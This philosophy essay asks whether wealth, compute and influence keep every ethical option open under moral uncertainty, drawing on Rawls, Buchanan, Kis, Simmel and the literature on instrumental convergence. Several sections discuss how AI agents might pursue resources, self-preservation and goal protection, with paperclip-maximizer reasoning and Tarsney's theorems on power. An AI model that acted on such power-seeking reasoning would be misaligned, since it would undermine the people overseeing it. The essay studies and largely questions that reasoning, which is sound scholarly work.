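# Are Wealth, Compute and Influence Neutral Stores of Option Value?

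## The claim that resources keep ethical options open

The neutrality claim is that resources are useful whichever ethical view proves right, so gathering them keeps every ethical option open. An ethical view is any moral theory or conception of the good that someone might hold, such as utilitarianism, a religious code or the belief that wild nature matters for its own sake. Resources are wealth, compute (computing power) and influence over other people or institutions. People who are unsure about ethics can use the claim to justify gathering resources first and deciding later how to use them. Parents recommend something like this policy to teenagers, and universities follow it with their endowments. Some researchers expect artificial agents to arrive at a version of it on their own.

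### Being unsure which view is right

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which ethical view is right, and it can persist even when all the facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a philosophy book about how to act in that condition, begins with the example of Alice, who has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in each case, but she doesn't know what she ought to do because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Similarly, a government might know every effect of a carbon tax and still not know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now.

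Philosophers describe this kind of doubt with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Each ethical view gives every available action a choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. MacAskill and colleagues defend a default rule of choosing the action with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by the person's credence in each view.

The sum gives strange results when the views disagree about how much is at stake. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a small firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One holds a collapsed person. The other may hold four people, though there is an even chance that they have already escaped. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism, which slightly prefers the room that may hold four, rating it −1 and the other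 room −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a duty-based theory, which prefers the visible victim and rates the same rooms −10,000 and −1,000. Weighting the ratings by credence and adding them gives −100.99 for the room that may hold four people and −11.98 for the room with the collapsed person, so the theory with one percent of the credence determines the choice. Any comparison of what money achieves under rival ethical views therefore needs a common scale.

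In research on artificial agents, credences can also represent how much support ethical theories have among people. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* ties them to how widely a society supports each theory, and *Accounting for Context* (2026) treats them as a stand-in for the share of a group that advocates it. An agent with such credences is uncertain because the people around it disagree, so learning more about ethics would largely mean learning more about what people think.

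### The worth of deciding later

Option value is the extra worth of being able to decide later, with better information, instead of committing now. It matters most when one of the choices is irreversible. The OECD handbook *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines an irreversible decision as one that commits resources or creates costs that nobody can later recover or reverse. Its example is a forest. An owner who clears it for crops this year can't preserve it next year, but an owner who leaves it standing can still do either. Economists use quasi-option value to measure what the owner gains by waiting until more is known. According to the handbook, waiting achieves nothing if nobody can find out more.

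Decision analysts value information by how much it would improve a person's choices. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Jonny, who sells ice cream. He has fifty cones, makes a dollar on each, and can reserve a stall on the beach for $10. He will sell every cone if the day is sunny and none if it rains. If sun and rain are equally likely, reserving the stall is worth $15 on average (half of $40, less half of $10), which beats staying at home. If a perfectly reliable forecaster told him the weather beforehand, he would reserve only on sunny days and make $20 on average, so the forecast is worth up to $5 to him.

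All of that $5 comes from the rainy days, because on a sunny day Jonny does what he would have done without the forecast. If he were too lazy to reserve a stall in any weather, the forecast would be worth nothing. MacAskill and colleagues set aside benefits such as peace of mind, so information has value in their calculation only when it might change what someone does. They apply the same method to ethics. An argument, intuition or experience counts as moral information if it ought to shift a person's confidence in some fundamental moral proposition, and its value is the difference between how well the person would choose with it and without it.

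### Gather first, choose later

The argument is that an agent does not know which ethical view is right but may know more later. If it commits to one view today, it may choose the wrong one. Resources would help whichever view it eventually settles on, so it should build them up, keep thinking, and use them when it has a better idea of what is worth doing with them.

For donors, this reasoning bears on when to give. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill asks whether someone who wants to do the most good should donate money as it comes in or invest it and give a larger sum later. People's intuitions about this are inconsistent. Hardly anyone objects when an altruistic 18-year-old spends four years at university in order to achieve more afterwards, or when a foundation preserves its endowment and pays out little more than the legal minimum of 5 percent. Yet many people find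 it odd for an individual to save now and donate later. MacAskill suspects that the difference is partly due to a bias towards what people already do.

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* gives this advice in nearly its pure form. It is about how to act for the best when the long-run effects of almost everything are unclear. It recommends expanding flexible resources, chiefly money and capable people, on the grounds that better-informed successors can direct them to goals that nobody can identify yet. It also recommends research that improves present estimates of what is worth doing. The money pays for this research, which in turn guides how the money is spent.

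The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about how humanity should prepare for AI far more capable than people, proposes aiming for a good intermediate state instead of a final utopia. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see that education keeps possibilities open. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. Forethought looks for the equivalent for societies and suggests, among others, material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. Its list of favourable conditions separately includes preserving optionality, so that a wide variety of futures remains possible.

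A similar argument appears in work on artificial intelligence, but about an agent's goals instead of ethical views. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves part of this. Tarsney treats each position an agent could occupy as a menu of the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. Suppose that more money, energy or compute keeps every old option on the menu and adds new ones around each, some of which make any given outcome a little more likely. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then find something better on the larger menu, whatever its preferences are, and will take at least a small risk to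 get there.

Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, since the agent can still act as it would have without it. Tarsney presents the link between more resources and more options as an idealization, and assumes throughout that agents are certain their preferences will stay the same.

In the argument about artificial agents, an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants tries to predict what it will do. In the argument from moral uncertainty, the agent doesn't know what it ought to want, and the conclusion is advice. Even the prediction doesn't follow from the usefulness of resources alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would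 not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

### A foundation with 100 units of money

In a small example, a foundation has 100 units of money. It gives a credence of one half to view A, on which it ought to relieve poverty, and one half to view B, on which it ought to protect wild species. Each unit is worth 1 if it goes to the right cause and 0 if it goes to the wrong one. Both views use the same scale, which avoids the problem that arose with the firefighting robot.

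| What the foundation does | Worth if A is right | Worth if B is right | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends everything on poverty now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Spends everything on species now | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Spends half on each now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learns which view is right, then spends | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Spending now is worth 50 in expectation. Learning first and then spending is worth 100. The option value is the difference, 50.

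Dividing the money doesn't close the gap. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss the policy of giving each moral theory a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in it. For this foundation, that means giving 50 units to each cause. The result is then certain to be worth 50, but the expected value is the same as before.

Option value also grows with the amount held, which is why the advice is to gather resources as well as to wait. A unit the foundation spends today is worth half a unit in expectation, while a unit it holds until it learns the answer is worth a whole one, so with 200 units the option value would be 100. Option value shrinks as the foundation becomes more confident in one view. With 100 units and a credence of 0.9 in view A, spending on poverty at once would be worth 90, and waiting would add only 10.

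Nobody learns for certain which ethical view is right. Suppose that study would point the foundation to the correct view nine times in ten. Following the result is then worth 90, and the option value falls from 50 to 40. If study pointed to the correct view three times in four, the option value would be 25. If it did no better than a coin toss, the foundation would have no reason to wait for it.

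MacAskill and colleagues give a less tidy example with partly realistic numbers. The head of a foundation has $10 million and can fund malaria nets, which produce a year of healthy life for every $100, or campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99 percent sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value. But the campaigns reach so many hens that, if she is wrong, they would do 38 times as much good as the nets. Given her present beliefs, the nets have the higher expected value, at 100,000 healthy years against the equivalent of 38,000 for the campaigns. Even so, knowing for certain whether the hens' conditions matter would be worth as much to her as adding $3.7 million to the grant, or 27 percent of the budget if she had to pay for the answer out of the $10 million.

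The answer is worth much less to her as it becomes less reliable. If she thinks the weight of philosophical argument is right 90 percent of the time, consulting it is worth $2.3 million. At 75 percent it is worth about $300,000, and at 70 percent it is worth nothing, because no answer from the philosophers would then change her choice of the nets.

### Five conditions behind the figure

Even if the foundation will learn the answer for certain, as in the simple example, the option value of 50 depends on five conditions about the money, the foundation and the world.

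1. Every view can use the resources. View A can turn 100 units into cash or medicine for poor households, and view B can turn the same 100 into nature reserves and rangers. Neither regards the money as useless, or as a bad thing for a foundation to have.

2. Getting the resources destroys nothing that any view prizes. The example starts with the money already in the account and enters no cost for how it got there. No household became poorer and no species lost its habitat so that the foundation could have 100 units.

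3. The resources can later buy what the chosen view asks for. Money is of use to view B only if people can exchange it for living species, and to view A only if they can exchange it for an end to poverty. Should anything of value disappear in the meantime, the money must be able to restore it or pay for something that view accepts in its place.

4. The holder will act on what it learns. When the foundation finds that B is right, it spends on species, however attached it has become to its poverty work or to its own endowment. A private donor has a simpler way to fail here, which is to keep the money. MacAskill suggests discounting the expected returns on savings by the chance of that happening, or paying the savings into a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to registered charities.

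5. The opportunities will still be there. The foundation can help as many households and protect as many species after its period of study as before, at the same price per unit. The 100 in the bottom row of the table is the same 100 that it could have achieved on the first day, had it known where to spend.

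## The view that resources serve every ethical view

The foundation's money had option value because it could fund either poverty relief or species protection. The best-known argument that some things are useful in this way to everyone comes from Rawls, who needed it for his theory of justice.

### Means to any system of ends

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which rules a society should adopt for sharing the benefits of cooperation. To find fair rules, he imagined people choosing them from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from each person their class, talents and temperament. It also hides their conception of the good, meaning their beliefs about what is worth pursuing in life, so that people who share a way of life can't band together and choose rules that favour it.

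But people who don't know what they want seem to have no basis for preferring one set of rules to another. Rawls's answer was primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. Society provides some of them: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions that allow people to respect themselves. Others, such as health and intelligence, come from nature. Rawls thought that rational plans of life differ in their final ends but all need primary goods to succeed. Someone behind the veil can therefore aim for more primary goods without knowing their own ends.

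Kis (2002) points out in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that wanting more primary goods is always rational only if nobody in ordinary life has a conflicting preference that outweighs having more of them. Kis calls this condition, which Rawls takes for granted, the assumption of neutrality. It is the neutrality claim applied to a longer list of goods.

Rawls saw a possible exception, because some people may find, once the veil of ignorance lifts, that they don't want a larger share for religious or other reasons. He replied that nobody has to accept more than they want, and that nobody suffers from having greater liberty. His reply works as long as people lose nothing by turning resources down or giving them away.

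Rawls also recommended keeping options open as a general rule for planning. He thought a sensible plan of life is detailed about the near future and vague about the distant one. People know they will want food next year, but they don't need to decide now what they will eat. If someone may later want to do one of several things and can't yet tell which, they should plan so that all of them stay possible, other things being equal. Rawls called this the principle of postponement. Primary goods suit such a plan because people can provide for them before settling the details.

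A plan of life can serve ethical aims as well as self-interest. Rawls assumed only that people have rational long-term plans of some kind, and a person's conception of the good can include relieving other people's poverty or protecting wild species. Buchanan (1975), in *Revisability and Rational Choice*, complains that many of Rawls's critics take a conception of the good to be a conception of the person's own good. If that reading were correct, the argument would not apply to ethical views.

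Rawls's theory gives less support to gathering wealth regardless of what is given up for it. He ranked basic liberties above income, and thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would refuse to trade liberty for money once their society could make those liberties effective. Wealth is one of several primary goods, so someone who gains it by losing another is not clearly better equipped for every plan.

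### Being ready to change one's mind

Buchanan applied Rawls's argument about different people with different ends to one person whose ends may change. Critics including Thomas Nagel had argued that Rawls's list favoured individualistic ways of life, and Buchanan answered that anyone who might be mistaken about the good has a reason to want what is on the list.

Buchanan's argument, as Kis reports it, starts from the premise that conceptions of the good are no less fallible than scientific theories. Someone who accepts this should be ready to revise their own conception and should keep an open mind about rival ones. That readiness achieves little if they can't discover their mistakes or do anything about them, so it is rational to want the conditions for both. Freedom of speech helps people discover mistakes by exposing them to objections and alternatives. To act on a new conception, they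 need assets they can use for almost any purpose, such as wealth. Buchanan concludes that a rational person will want more of Rawls's primary goods, whatever that person now believes about the good.

This is an early form of the option-value argument. The argument needs both learning and resources, because the foundation would gain nothing from learning the answer if it had no money to act on it.

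Buchanan compares the argument with John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. Mill held that people need liberty to find out by experience what makes them happy, and that society will be happiest if everyone is equally free to experiment. Buchanan doesn't assume that a good life is a happy one or that utilitarianism is true, so a monk can accept the argument as easily as a utilitarian, provided he admits he might be wrong.

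The argument doesn't settle how much present good people should forgo for the sake of flexibility. Someone who gives away every spare pound and someone who gives away none may both agree that wealth would help them act on a new view. Kis goes further, replying that people can admit they are fallible without having any reason to save for a view they now believe to be false.

### Money as the purest tool

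In *The Philosophy of Money* (1978; first published in German in 1900), the sociologist Simmel explains why wealth is so flexible. Most means disappear in achieving an end, as firewood does in heating a room. A tool survives, and people can later find uses its maker never considered. The more uses a tool has, the more valuable it is and the less it is tied to any one of them.

Simmel considered money the purest example of a tool. A shoemaker who wants bread can barter for it only if the baker wants shoes. With money, the shoemaker can sell shoes to anyone who wants them and buy bread from any baker. Money has no purpose of its own and works the same way whatever goods are exchanged.

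Simmel concluded that a sum of money is worth more than the thing it buys, because its value equals that of the object plus the value of a free choice among countless other objects. Money also lets its owner choose when to buy. Someone who trades fish for furs in summer gives up food that is good to eat now but will soon spoil, and gets clothing that will last but is of no use until winter. Money avoids both drawbacks and, in Simmel's phrase, turns the possibility of all values into "the value of all possibilities".

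Skills are less flexible than money. A worker can seldom transfer skill in one trade to another, whereas an investor can usually move money, though sometimes at a loss. So a foundation that spends money training fifty specialists in rural poverty has committed itself more than one that keeps the same money in the bank.

Simmel also mentions the English Quakers, whose ethical views ruled out most of what their neighbours valued. They refused to swear oaths, and so could not hold public office. They rejected finery and sport, and even gave up farming because they would not pay tithes to the Church. They could still make money, and they worked hard at it. This is useful evidence for the neutrality claim, because even a demanding and unusual ethics left wealth acceptable. It is weaker evidence that money could buy what the Quakers most cared about, because Simmel describes moneymaking as the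 only worldly interest left to them, and thought people in general tend to turn money from a means into an end.

Wealth also brings influence before its owner has spent any of it. According to Simmel, a rich man affects other people by what he could do as well as by what he does. Merchants serve him better, and strangers defer to him even if they have nothing to gain. Simmel notes that the German word for a fortune, *Vermögen*, also means being able to do something. This influence depends on the money having many possible uses, and it is greatest when the fortune is in cash or easy to turn into cash. An undecided foundation might benefit in the same way, because charities, officials and researchers with all kinds of views court it.

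Poor people have almost no choice about how to use their income, because it has to cover food, rent and clothing. Each further unit of income brings more freedom than the last, up to a fairly high level. The foundation in the example had no such fixed needs. If rent and salaries took 40 of its 100 units whichever view proved right, it could hold only the other 60 until it had an answer, and the option value would fall from 50 to 30. Small holdings may therefore have little or no option value even if large ones have a great deal.

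Money's advantage depends on its holder being able to buy one thing instead of another. Simmel accepts that this advantage disappears when a seller refuses on principle, or when a boycott or cartel blocks the purchase and the buyer can't accept a substitute. He also limits his claim about money's many uses to economic purposes, which leaves open whether every ethical view has enough of those purposes for money to help with it.

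### From paperclips to lotteries

The formal version of the claim grew out of concern about artificial intelligence. Tarsney names Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, writing in 2008, as its most prominent advocates. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will make fewer if someone destroys it or changes its goal, so it has a reason to protect itself and its goal. It also has a reason to acquire knowledge and resources, which would help it make more. This reasoning does not depend on the goal being paperclips.

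Later writers grouped most of these aims under the concept of power, which Omohundro and Bostrom had hardly used. Some proved theorems about power, but only for agents with particular kinds of goals or in particular environments. Tarsney wanted a definition of power, and a proof of its usefulness, that would hold for goals of any kind.

In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face. Each strategy gives a probability to each outcome, and these probabilities make up a lottery. The agent can also choose between strategies at random, which gives it mixtures of their lotteries. The agent's power is the menu of lotteries available to it.

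This definition doesn't refer to the agent's goals. They enter separately, as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance about the goals by drawing the utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike and give every possible pattern of utilities some chance of occurring. In effect, it excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. For a person unsure about ethics, the unknown utility function can represent the unknown correct ethical view.

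For example, suppose a small foundation works in a region where exactly one of three things will happen: poverty will end, an endangered species will recover, or neither will occur. The foundation has two plans. Plan 1 gives a 50 percent chance of ending poverty, a 20 percent chance of saving the species and a 30 percent chance of neither. Plan 2 swaps the chances of ending poverty and saving the species.

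A modest grant would add a third plan, with an 80 percent chance of ending poverty and a 10 percent chance of each of the other outcomes. A large grant would instead add three new plans, each with an 80 percent chance of a different outcome and a 10 percent chance of each of the others. For each of three ethical views, the table gives the foundation's best chance of achieving the outcome that matters on that view. On the third view, people should leave the region as it is.

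| What matters | Original two plans | After the modest grant | After the large grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending poverty | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Saving the species | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Leaving the region as it is | 30% | 30% | 80% |

The large grant removes no options, even though its plans are new. If the foundation picks one of them at random, with probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7, it reproduces Plan 1 exactly, and a similar mixture reproduces Plan 2.

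### Two proofs

Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers cases like the modest grant, in which one menu contains every lottery in another and at least one more. In such cases, a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose the larger menu than the smaller one.

An agent can't do worse with the larger menu, because it includes everything on the smaller one. The rest of the proof shows that some agents do strictly better. Because an agent can mix strategies at random, the lotteries on the smaller menu form a solid shape with no dents or holes. A flat surface can therefore separate this shape from a lottery found only on the larger menu. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives a set of utilities for which that lottery is better than anything inside the shape. Slightly different utilities give the same result, so the random draw has some chance of landing in this range of goals. Agents with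 these goals choose the larger menu. The rest are indifferent and choose at random, so the larger menu has better than even odds of being chosen.

Someone who cares only about the species is among those indifferent to the modest grant, because the foundation's best chance of saving the species is 50 percent with or without it.

Proposition 2 covers the large grant, where the larger menu contains every lottery on the smaller menu and any lottery close enough to one of them. Tarsney proves that an agent drawn at random will then choose the larger menu with probability 1.

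To prove this, Tarsney takes the best lottery on the smaller menu by the agent's own standard. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it prefers some outcome to another, so moving a tiny amount of probability from the worse outcome to the better one produces a slightly better lottery. This lottery must be on the larger menu, because that menu has room on every side of the smaller one. For instance, if ending poverty is what matters, the foundation can start from Plan 1 and move one percentage point from "neither" to "poverty ends". The large grant can provide the resulting lottery of 51, 20 and 29 percent, but the original two plans can't.

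Proposition 2 is the strongest form of the neutrality claim because it holds for every ranking of outcomes, including rankings no one has ever proposed. But how much risk an agent should accept for the larger menu depends on the agent's ethical view. Suppose the foundation could gamble for the large grant, and a failed gamble would leave no chance of the outcome that matters on a given view. If only poverty matters, the gamble would be worth taking as long as the chance of failure was below 37.5 percent. If people should leave the region alone, the limit would be 62.5 percent, because the original plans serve that view so badly.

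These theorems are about menus, so applying them to wealth means assuming that wealth enlarges a menu in the way they require. Tarsney calls this assumption an idealisation, and considers the link more tenuous for resources than for survival or information. A destroyed agent can bring about only what will happen without it, which a surviving agent could usually also bring about by doing nothing. No equally simple argument shows that an extra million dollars would help to achieve every possible end.

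### The objection that this is true by definition

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that claims about the usefulness of power can be too easy to prove. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then more power must be useful. But a free supply of birthday candles or a free ability to dance the Macarena is useful in the same sense, and nobody infers that superintelligent machines will seek either one. This kind of power also depends on an agent's ends, so an observer who doesn't know those ends can't tell what having more of it would involve.

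Defining power as having more options avoids the triviality, but Gallow doubts that more power, so defined, is always useful. Choosing among more options takes longer, so a sensible person may prefer a short list that someone else has selected. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment and spoil relationships.

Tarsney replies that the propositions are elementary but not tautologies. Unlike the definition that Gallow attacks, they measure power without reference to the agent's own ends. Tarsney adds that they have consequences worth knowing, including a willingness to take risks for a larger menu of options, and that they combine several separate claims, such as those about survival and information, into one.

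This answers the charge of triviality, at least for Tarsney's definitions. But the birthday candle example still raises a problem for applying the results to wealth. A free box of candles, like the modest grant, enlarges a menu in only one direction, and it benefits only people with a use for candles. The neutrality claim requires that money enlarge the menu in every direction, which the propositions don't show.

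Gallow tried a similar exercise, assuming that an agent's desires are random and calculating which choices they would favour. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave the agent more choices later, but no general tendency to acquire resources. An agent whose only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to accumulate wealth first. Similarly, Gallow argues, being a billionaire might help a person with many ends, but trying to become one takes time and will probably fail.

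Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that these costs would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the costs will be low without assuming something about the agent's desires. The same applies to ethical views. On one view, the cost of making a fortune might be a few years of dull work, while on another it might include the animals the business killed. Someone undecided between ethical views can't add up the costs of gathering resources without using some view about what counts as a cost.

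### Fixed aims and real choices

Tarsney assumes that preferences stay fixed, which seems odd in an argument about people who expect to change their minds. One way to reconcile the two is to say that the person always aims to do what is right, and that each ethical view is a hypothesis about what that is. Changing one's view is then a form of learning. Buchanan's argument works this way, since the person revises a conception of the good because it may be mistaken.

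The result can reverse if the foundation's aim changes. Suppose the founder of the small foundation cares only about ending poverty, but future trustees will care only about leaving the region as it is. With the large grant, the trustees would follow the plan that makes "neither" 80 percent likely, and the chance of ending poverty would be 10 percent. Without the grant, they would have only the original two plans, and that chance would be at least 20 percent, so by the founder's standards the foundation is better off without it.

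Tarsney concedes that in most if not all real choices, each action closes off some possibilities that others would leave open, so one menu rarely if ever contains the whole of another. If the foundation has to spend ten years raising the large grant, it gives up whatever it could have done for the region in those years, so neither menu contains the other and Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. Tarsney defends the propositions as useful approximations, and points out that economists and philosophers learn from theorems about free information even though information is almost never free.

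Tarsney also offers a looser way to compare menus, by asking whether one would contain the other if the outcomes swapped labels. On this measure, strong control over poverty is more power than weak control over the survival of a species, although neither menu contains the other. If the smaller menu fits inside the larger with room to spare after the swap, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger. But someone who cares about the species would still do worse by choosing control over poverty. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no such measure can rank every pair of positions.

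The formal case is much stronger for an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power would have every option available to anyone else, so no other position could be better, whatever the agent valued. Even coming close to absolute power would attract most agents, unless they already expected to do well or the attempt would require large sacrifices. In a world more like the present one, even the most powerful people have nothing close to this, and seeking power usually brings large risks and can rule out a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks the results may have relatively little predictive value for agents in such a world.

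## The view that resources favour some ethical views

An agent with limited power can bring about only some outcomes, so it matters which ones its resources can bring about. Within two years of *A Theory of Justice*, critics of Rawls argued that the means he thought useful for any purpose are more useful for some purposes than for others. If they are right, someone who gathers wealth while undecided between ethical views is already helping some of those views more than others.

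### Individualists and socialists

Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz each published a version of the objection in 1973, and Adrian Piper summarises both in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Nagel argued that the concept of primary goods biases the choice of principles towards individualism, and against conceptions of the good that depend on relationships between people. When the veil of ignorance lifts, some people may find that they have agreed to social arrangements that violate their deepest convictions. Schwartz's example was a woman who discovers that she is a socialist. She could not accept a society that prefers more wealth to less, which is what a preference for more primary goods leads to.

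Vidu (2007), in *Limits in the Theory of Political Neutrality*, traces Nagel's complaint to Rawls's distribution of primary goods as individual shares. These shares are not equally valuable on every conception of the good. Someone who wants a private farm can buy one with their share, but someone who wants to live in a village that works its land in common needs other people to want the same thing.

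This can weaken the argument for option value even if money harms no ethical view. Suppose the foundation with 100 units of money has a credence of one half that it ought to relieve poverty, and one half that it ought to build communities that hold property in common. Money can buy land and buildings for such communities but not the commitment of their members, so each unit achieves only a fifth as much on the communal view. Spending everything on poverty now has an expected value of 50. Learning which view is right and then spending has an expected value of 60, which is half of 100 plus half of 20. The option value is 10, compared with 50 when money served both views equally well. If money could do nothing for communal life, the option value would be zero.

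### Two societies

Kis asks whether it is rational for people with any conception of the good to prefer Rawls's list of primary goods to every other list, and whether they would all want the same mix of the goods on it. Rawls partly addressed the second question by ranking liberties above opportunities, and opportunities above income. He did not say how to weigh income against the social conditions for self-respect, which he thought might be the most important primary good.

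Kis compares two societies that both protect basic rights. In the individualist society, most property is private, strangers trade in markets, and people join and leave associations as they please. In the communal society, several people have claims on the same land or goods, relatives and neighbours owe one another help that isn't specified in advance, and people are born into groups that shape their pursuits for life.

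Rawls's account of self-respect favours the individualist society. He thought that people gain self-respect from having the same rights as other citizens and from freely associating with people who share their interests. Markets are also likely to produce more income. So on his account, self-respect and income tend to go together.

A defender of the communal society can reply that self-respect should rest on belonging, tradition and a shared identity. Kis stresses that this is an ethical claim about what ought to give people a sense of worth, so psychologists could not settle it by measuring which society makes its members feel more secure. Both sides can hear all the arguments and still reasonably disagree.

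The two sides therefore disagree about which things are all-purpose means. A family in the communal society prepares for an uncertain future by helping its neighbours, who will help it in turn, while a family in the individualist society builds up a bank balance. An undecided person who builds up a bank balance is preparing for the future in the individualist way.

Kis also considers "manna", an imaginary resource from the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman that would be neutral by definition. People can divide it without limit and turn it into any physical object they want. The foundation's money behaved like manna in the example where each unit was worth 1 on either view. But Kis points out that people ordinarily hold bundles of different goods, which they can't freely turn into one another. Imagining manna doesn't tell anyone how to compare these bundles.

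### Saving for a change of mind

Buchanan wanted people to hold flexible assets in case they were wrong about the good. Kis denies that fallible people must treat their present beliefs and their possible future beliefs alike. To believe something is to think it true, so someone who gives a conflicting belief an equal chance of being true doesn't really hold the original belief. People also examine their convictions in light of their other beliefs, so those with different convictions may need different conditions for discovering their mistakes.

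Kis gives the example of an old-fashioned conservative who thinks a way of life deserves respect because it belongs to an existing tradition. He also thinks too much public criticism could destroy the tradition and lead to ethical anarchy. He can admit that he may be mistaken without wanting as much free speech as possible. He would prefer to let a few wise and discreet people think freely. So even freedom of speech, which Buchanan took to be a tool for correcting any view, is more welcome on some views than on others.

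Kis's other example is an ascetic. Because there is so much misery in the world, he believes the only life worth living is one of working very hard and giving away everything beyond bare subsistence. He accepts that he may one day become a hedonist, perhaps when he is too old to earn, for reasons he can't now foresee. According to Buchanan's argument, he should save some of his income in case this happens.

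But if the ascetic saves, he can't fully live by his present convictions. Kis therefore thinks that saving is a profound ethical choice, not a neutral precaution. If the ascetic still thinks his view is true, he must condemn a later turn to hedonism and refuse to pay for it, and he should feel regret and shame at the thought that he might change. If he thinks he ought to save, he has already abandoned the view that he ought to give everything away.

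This argument works best against people who hold one view outright. The undecided foundation doesn't, so it can hold money back without contradicting itself. Even a fairly convinced ascetic might not hold the view outright, but have a credence of 0.9 in asceticism and 0.1 in something else. Kis's example still creates a problem for undecided people, because holding on to money is wrong under asceticism, so anyone who keeps a fund while deciding whether asceticism is right acts against it in the meantime. Keeping a fund did not conflict with poverty relief or species protection in this way, at least in the simple example.

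### Winning people over

Rawls answered the charge of individualism in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He accepted that some ways of life would do better than others in a just society. People who wanted a communal life would be free to form communities. He questioned whether we should regret the loss of a way of life that could not keep its followers under equal freedom and toleration.

Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, makes a similar defence. As Kis reports it, the cost of a way of life depends on how many other people, judging freely among the alternatives, want to share it. If socialists can't persuade enough people to join them, they will struggle to raise the money for a socialist community, but this doesn't show that primary goods are biased against them. Vidu adds that, for Kymlicka, distributing goods in common shares would restrict individual autonomy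 more than distributing them in individual shares restricts communal life.

Kis notices a gap in this defence. Communal projects may fail because people already live in an individualist society, not because they would prefer it to a communal one. To fill the gap, a defender could argue that free choices would lead to private property and markets from any starting point. Communalists would then have no reasonable complaint, because their own society would have become individualist without coercion.

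Kis replies that a communal society can become individualist without anyone choosing the change. Suppose its members use their spare time to earn extra goods in the market but still share everything they shared before. At first everybody gains. But higher incomes lead to population growth, which strains the system of sharing until only the market can keep people alive.

Or suppose that people with a surplus one year sell part of it, each expecting the others to go on sharing. So many sell that the sharing collapses. Families that have a bad year must then borrow, which leaves them nothing to share later. In both stories people choose individual transactions, but nobody chooses to replace one society with the other.

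People in an individualist society who refuse to join a commune are deciding whether to live communally while surrounded by markets, not choosing between two societies. Living communally in those conditions may be much harder than in a wholly communal society. Kis concludes that the success of markets is weak evidence of their moral worth. Communalists could even argue that a constitution should limit private property to stop people from undermining arrangements they value. Kis thinks they are wrong, but doesn't think the success of markets can prove it.

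So the price of pursuing an ethical view gives an undecided foundation no evidence about whether the view is right. A communal project may be expensive because few people want it, or because its members would have to live among people who organise their lives differently.

Kis considers judging which society is fairer by comparing the poorest communalists in the individualist society with the poorest individualists in the communal one. If their incomes are the same, the fairer society is the one that burdens its dissenters' self-respect less. But on this test a burden counts only if the sense of deprivation is justified. A convinced individualist will think the communalist's complaint rests on a mistake, and the communalist will think the same of the individualist's. So nobody can decide which burden is greater without first deciding which conception is right.

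### What citizens need

Rawls later based primary goods on what citizens need as free and equal members of society, rather than on what any rational person wants. His 1982 essay *Social unity and primary goods* connects them to a particular conception of the person, and the 1999 revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* changes the account of their nature and justification.

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls tried to dispel the idea that his theory was arbitrarily biased towards individualism. According to Kis, Rawls makes explicit in this essay that he did not mean neutrality of outcome. On this account, political institutions can be fair even if some ways of life attract fewer followers than others.

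The new basis rests on three factual claims, which Kis finds in Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). First, ideas of justice are implicit in the institutions of a constitutional democracy. Second, living under those institutions leads most citizens to share similar political intuitions. Third, people whose religious or ethical views conflict with these intuitions tend in the long run to change those views, because they want their beliefs to be consistent and the institutions keep reinforcing the intuitions. If these claims are true, citizens will eventually hold only conceptions of the good that are compatible with the list of primary goods.

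Kis doubts that political convictions are always harder to change than religious ones. He objects that, even if they are, the theory now applies only to people who already live in a constitutional democracy, so it can't be used to judge whether such a democracy is better than other kinds of society.

The revision also addresses a different question from the undecided donor's. Citizens may agree on what they can fairly claim from one another even if those goods are not equally useful to them all. An ascetic could accept that everyone is entitled to a fair income and still have no reason to build up a fortune. The revised theory may save Rawls's account of justice, but it drops the claim that more primary goods are useful whichever ethical view proves right.

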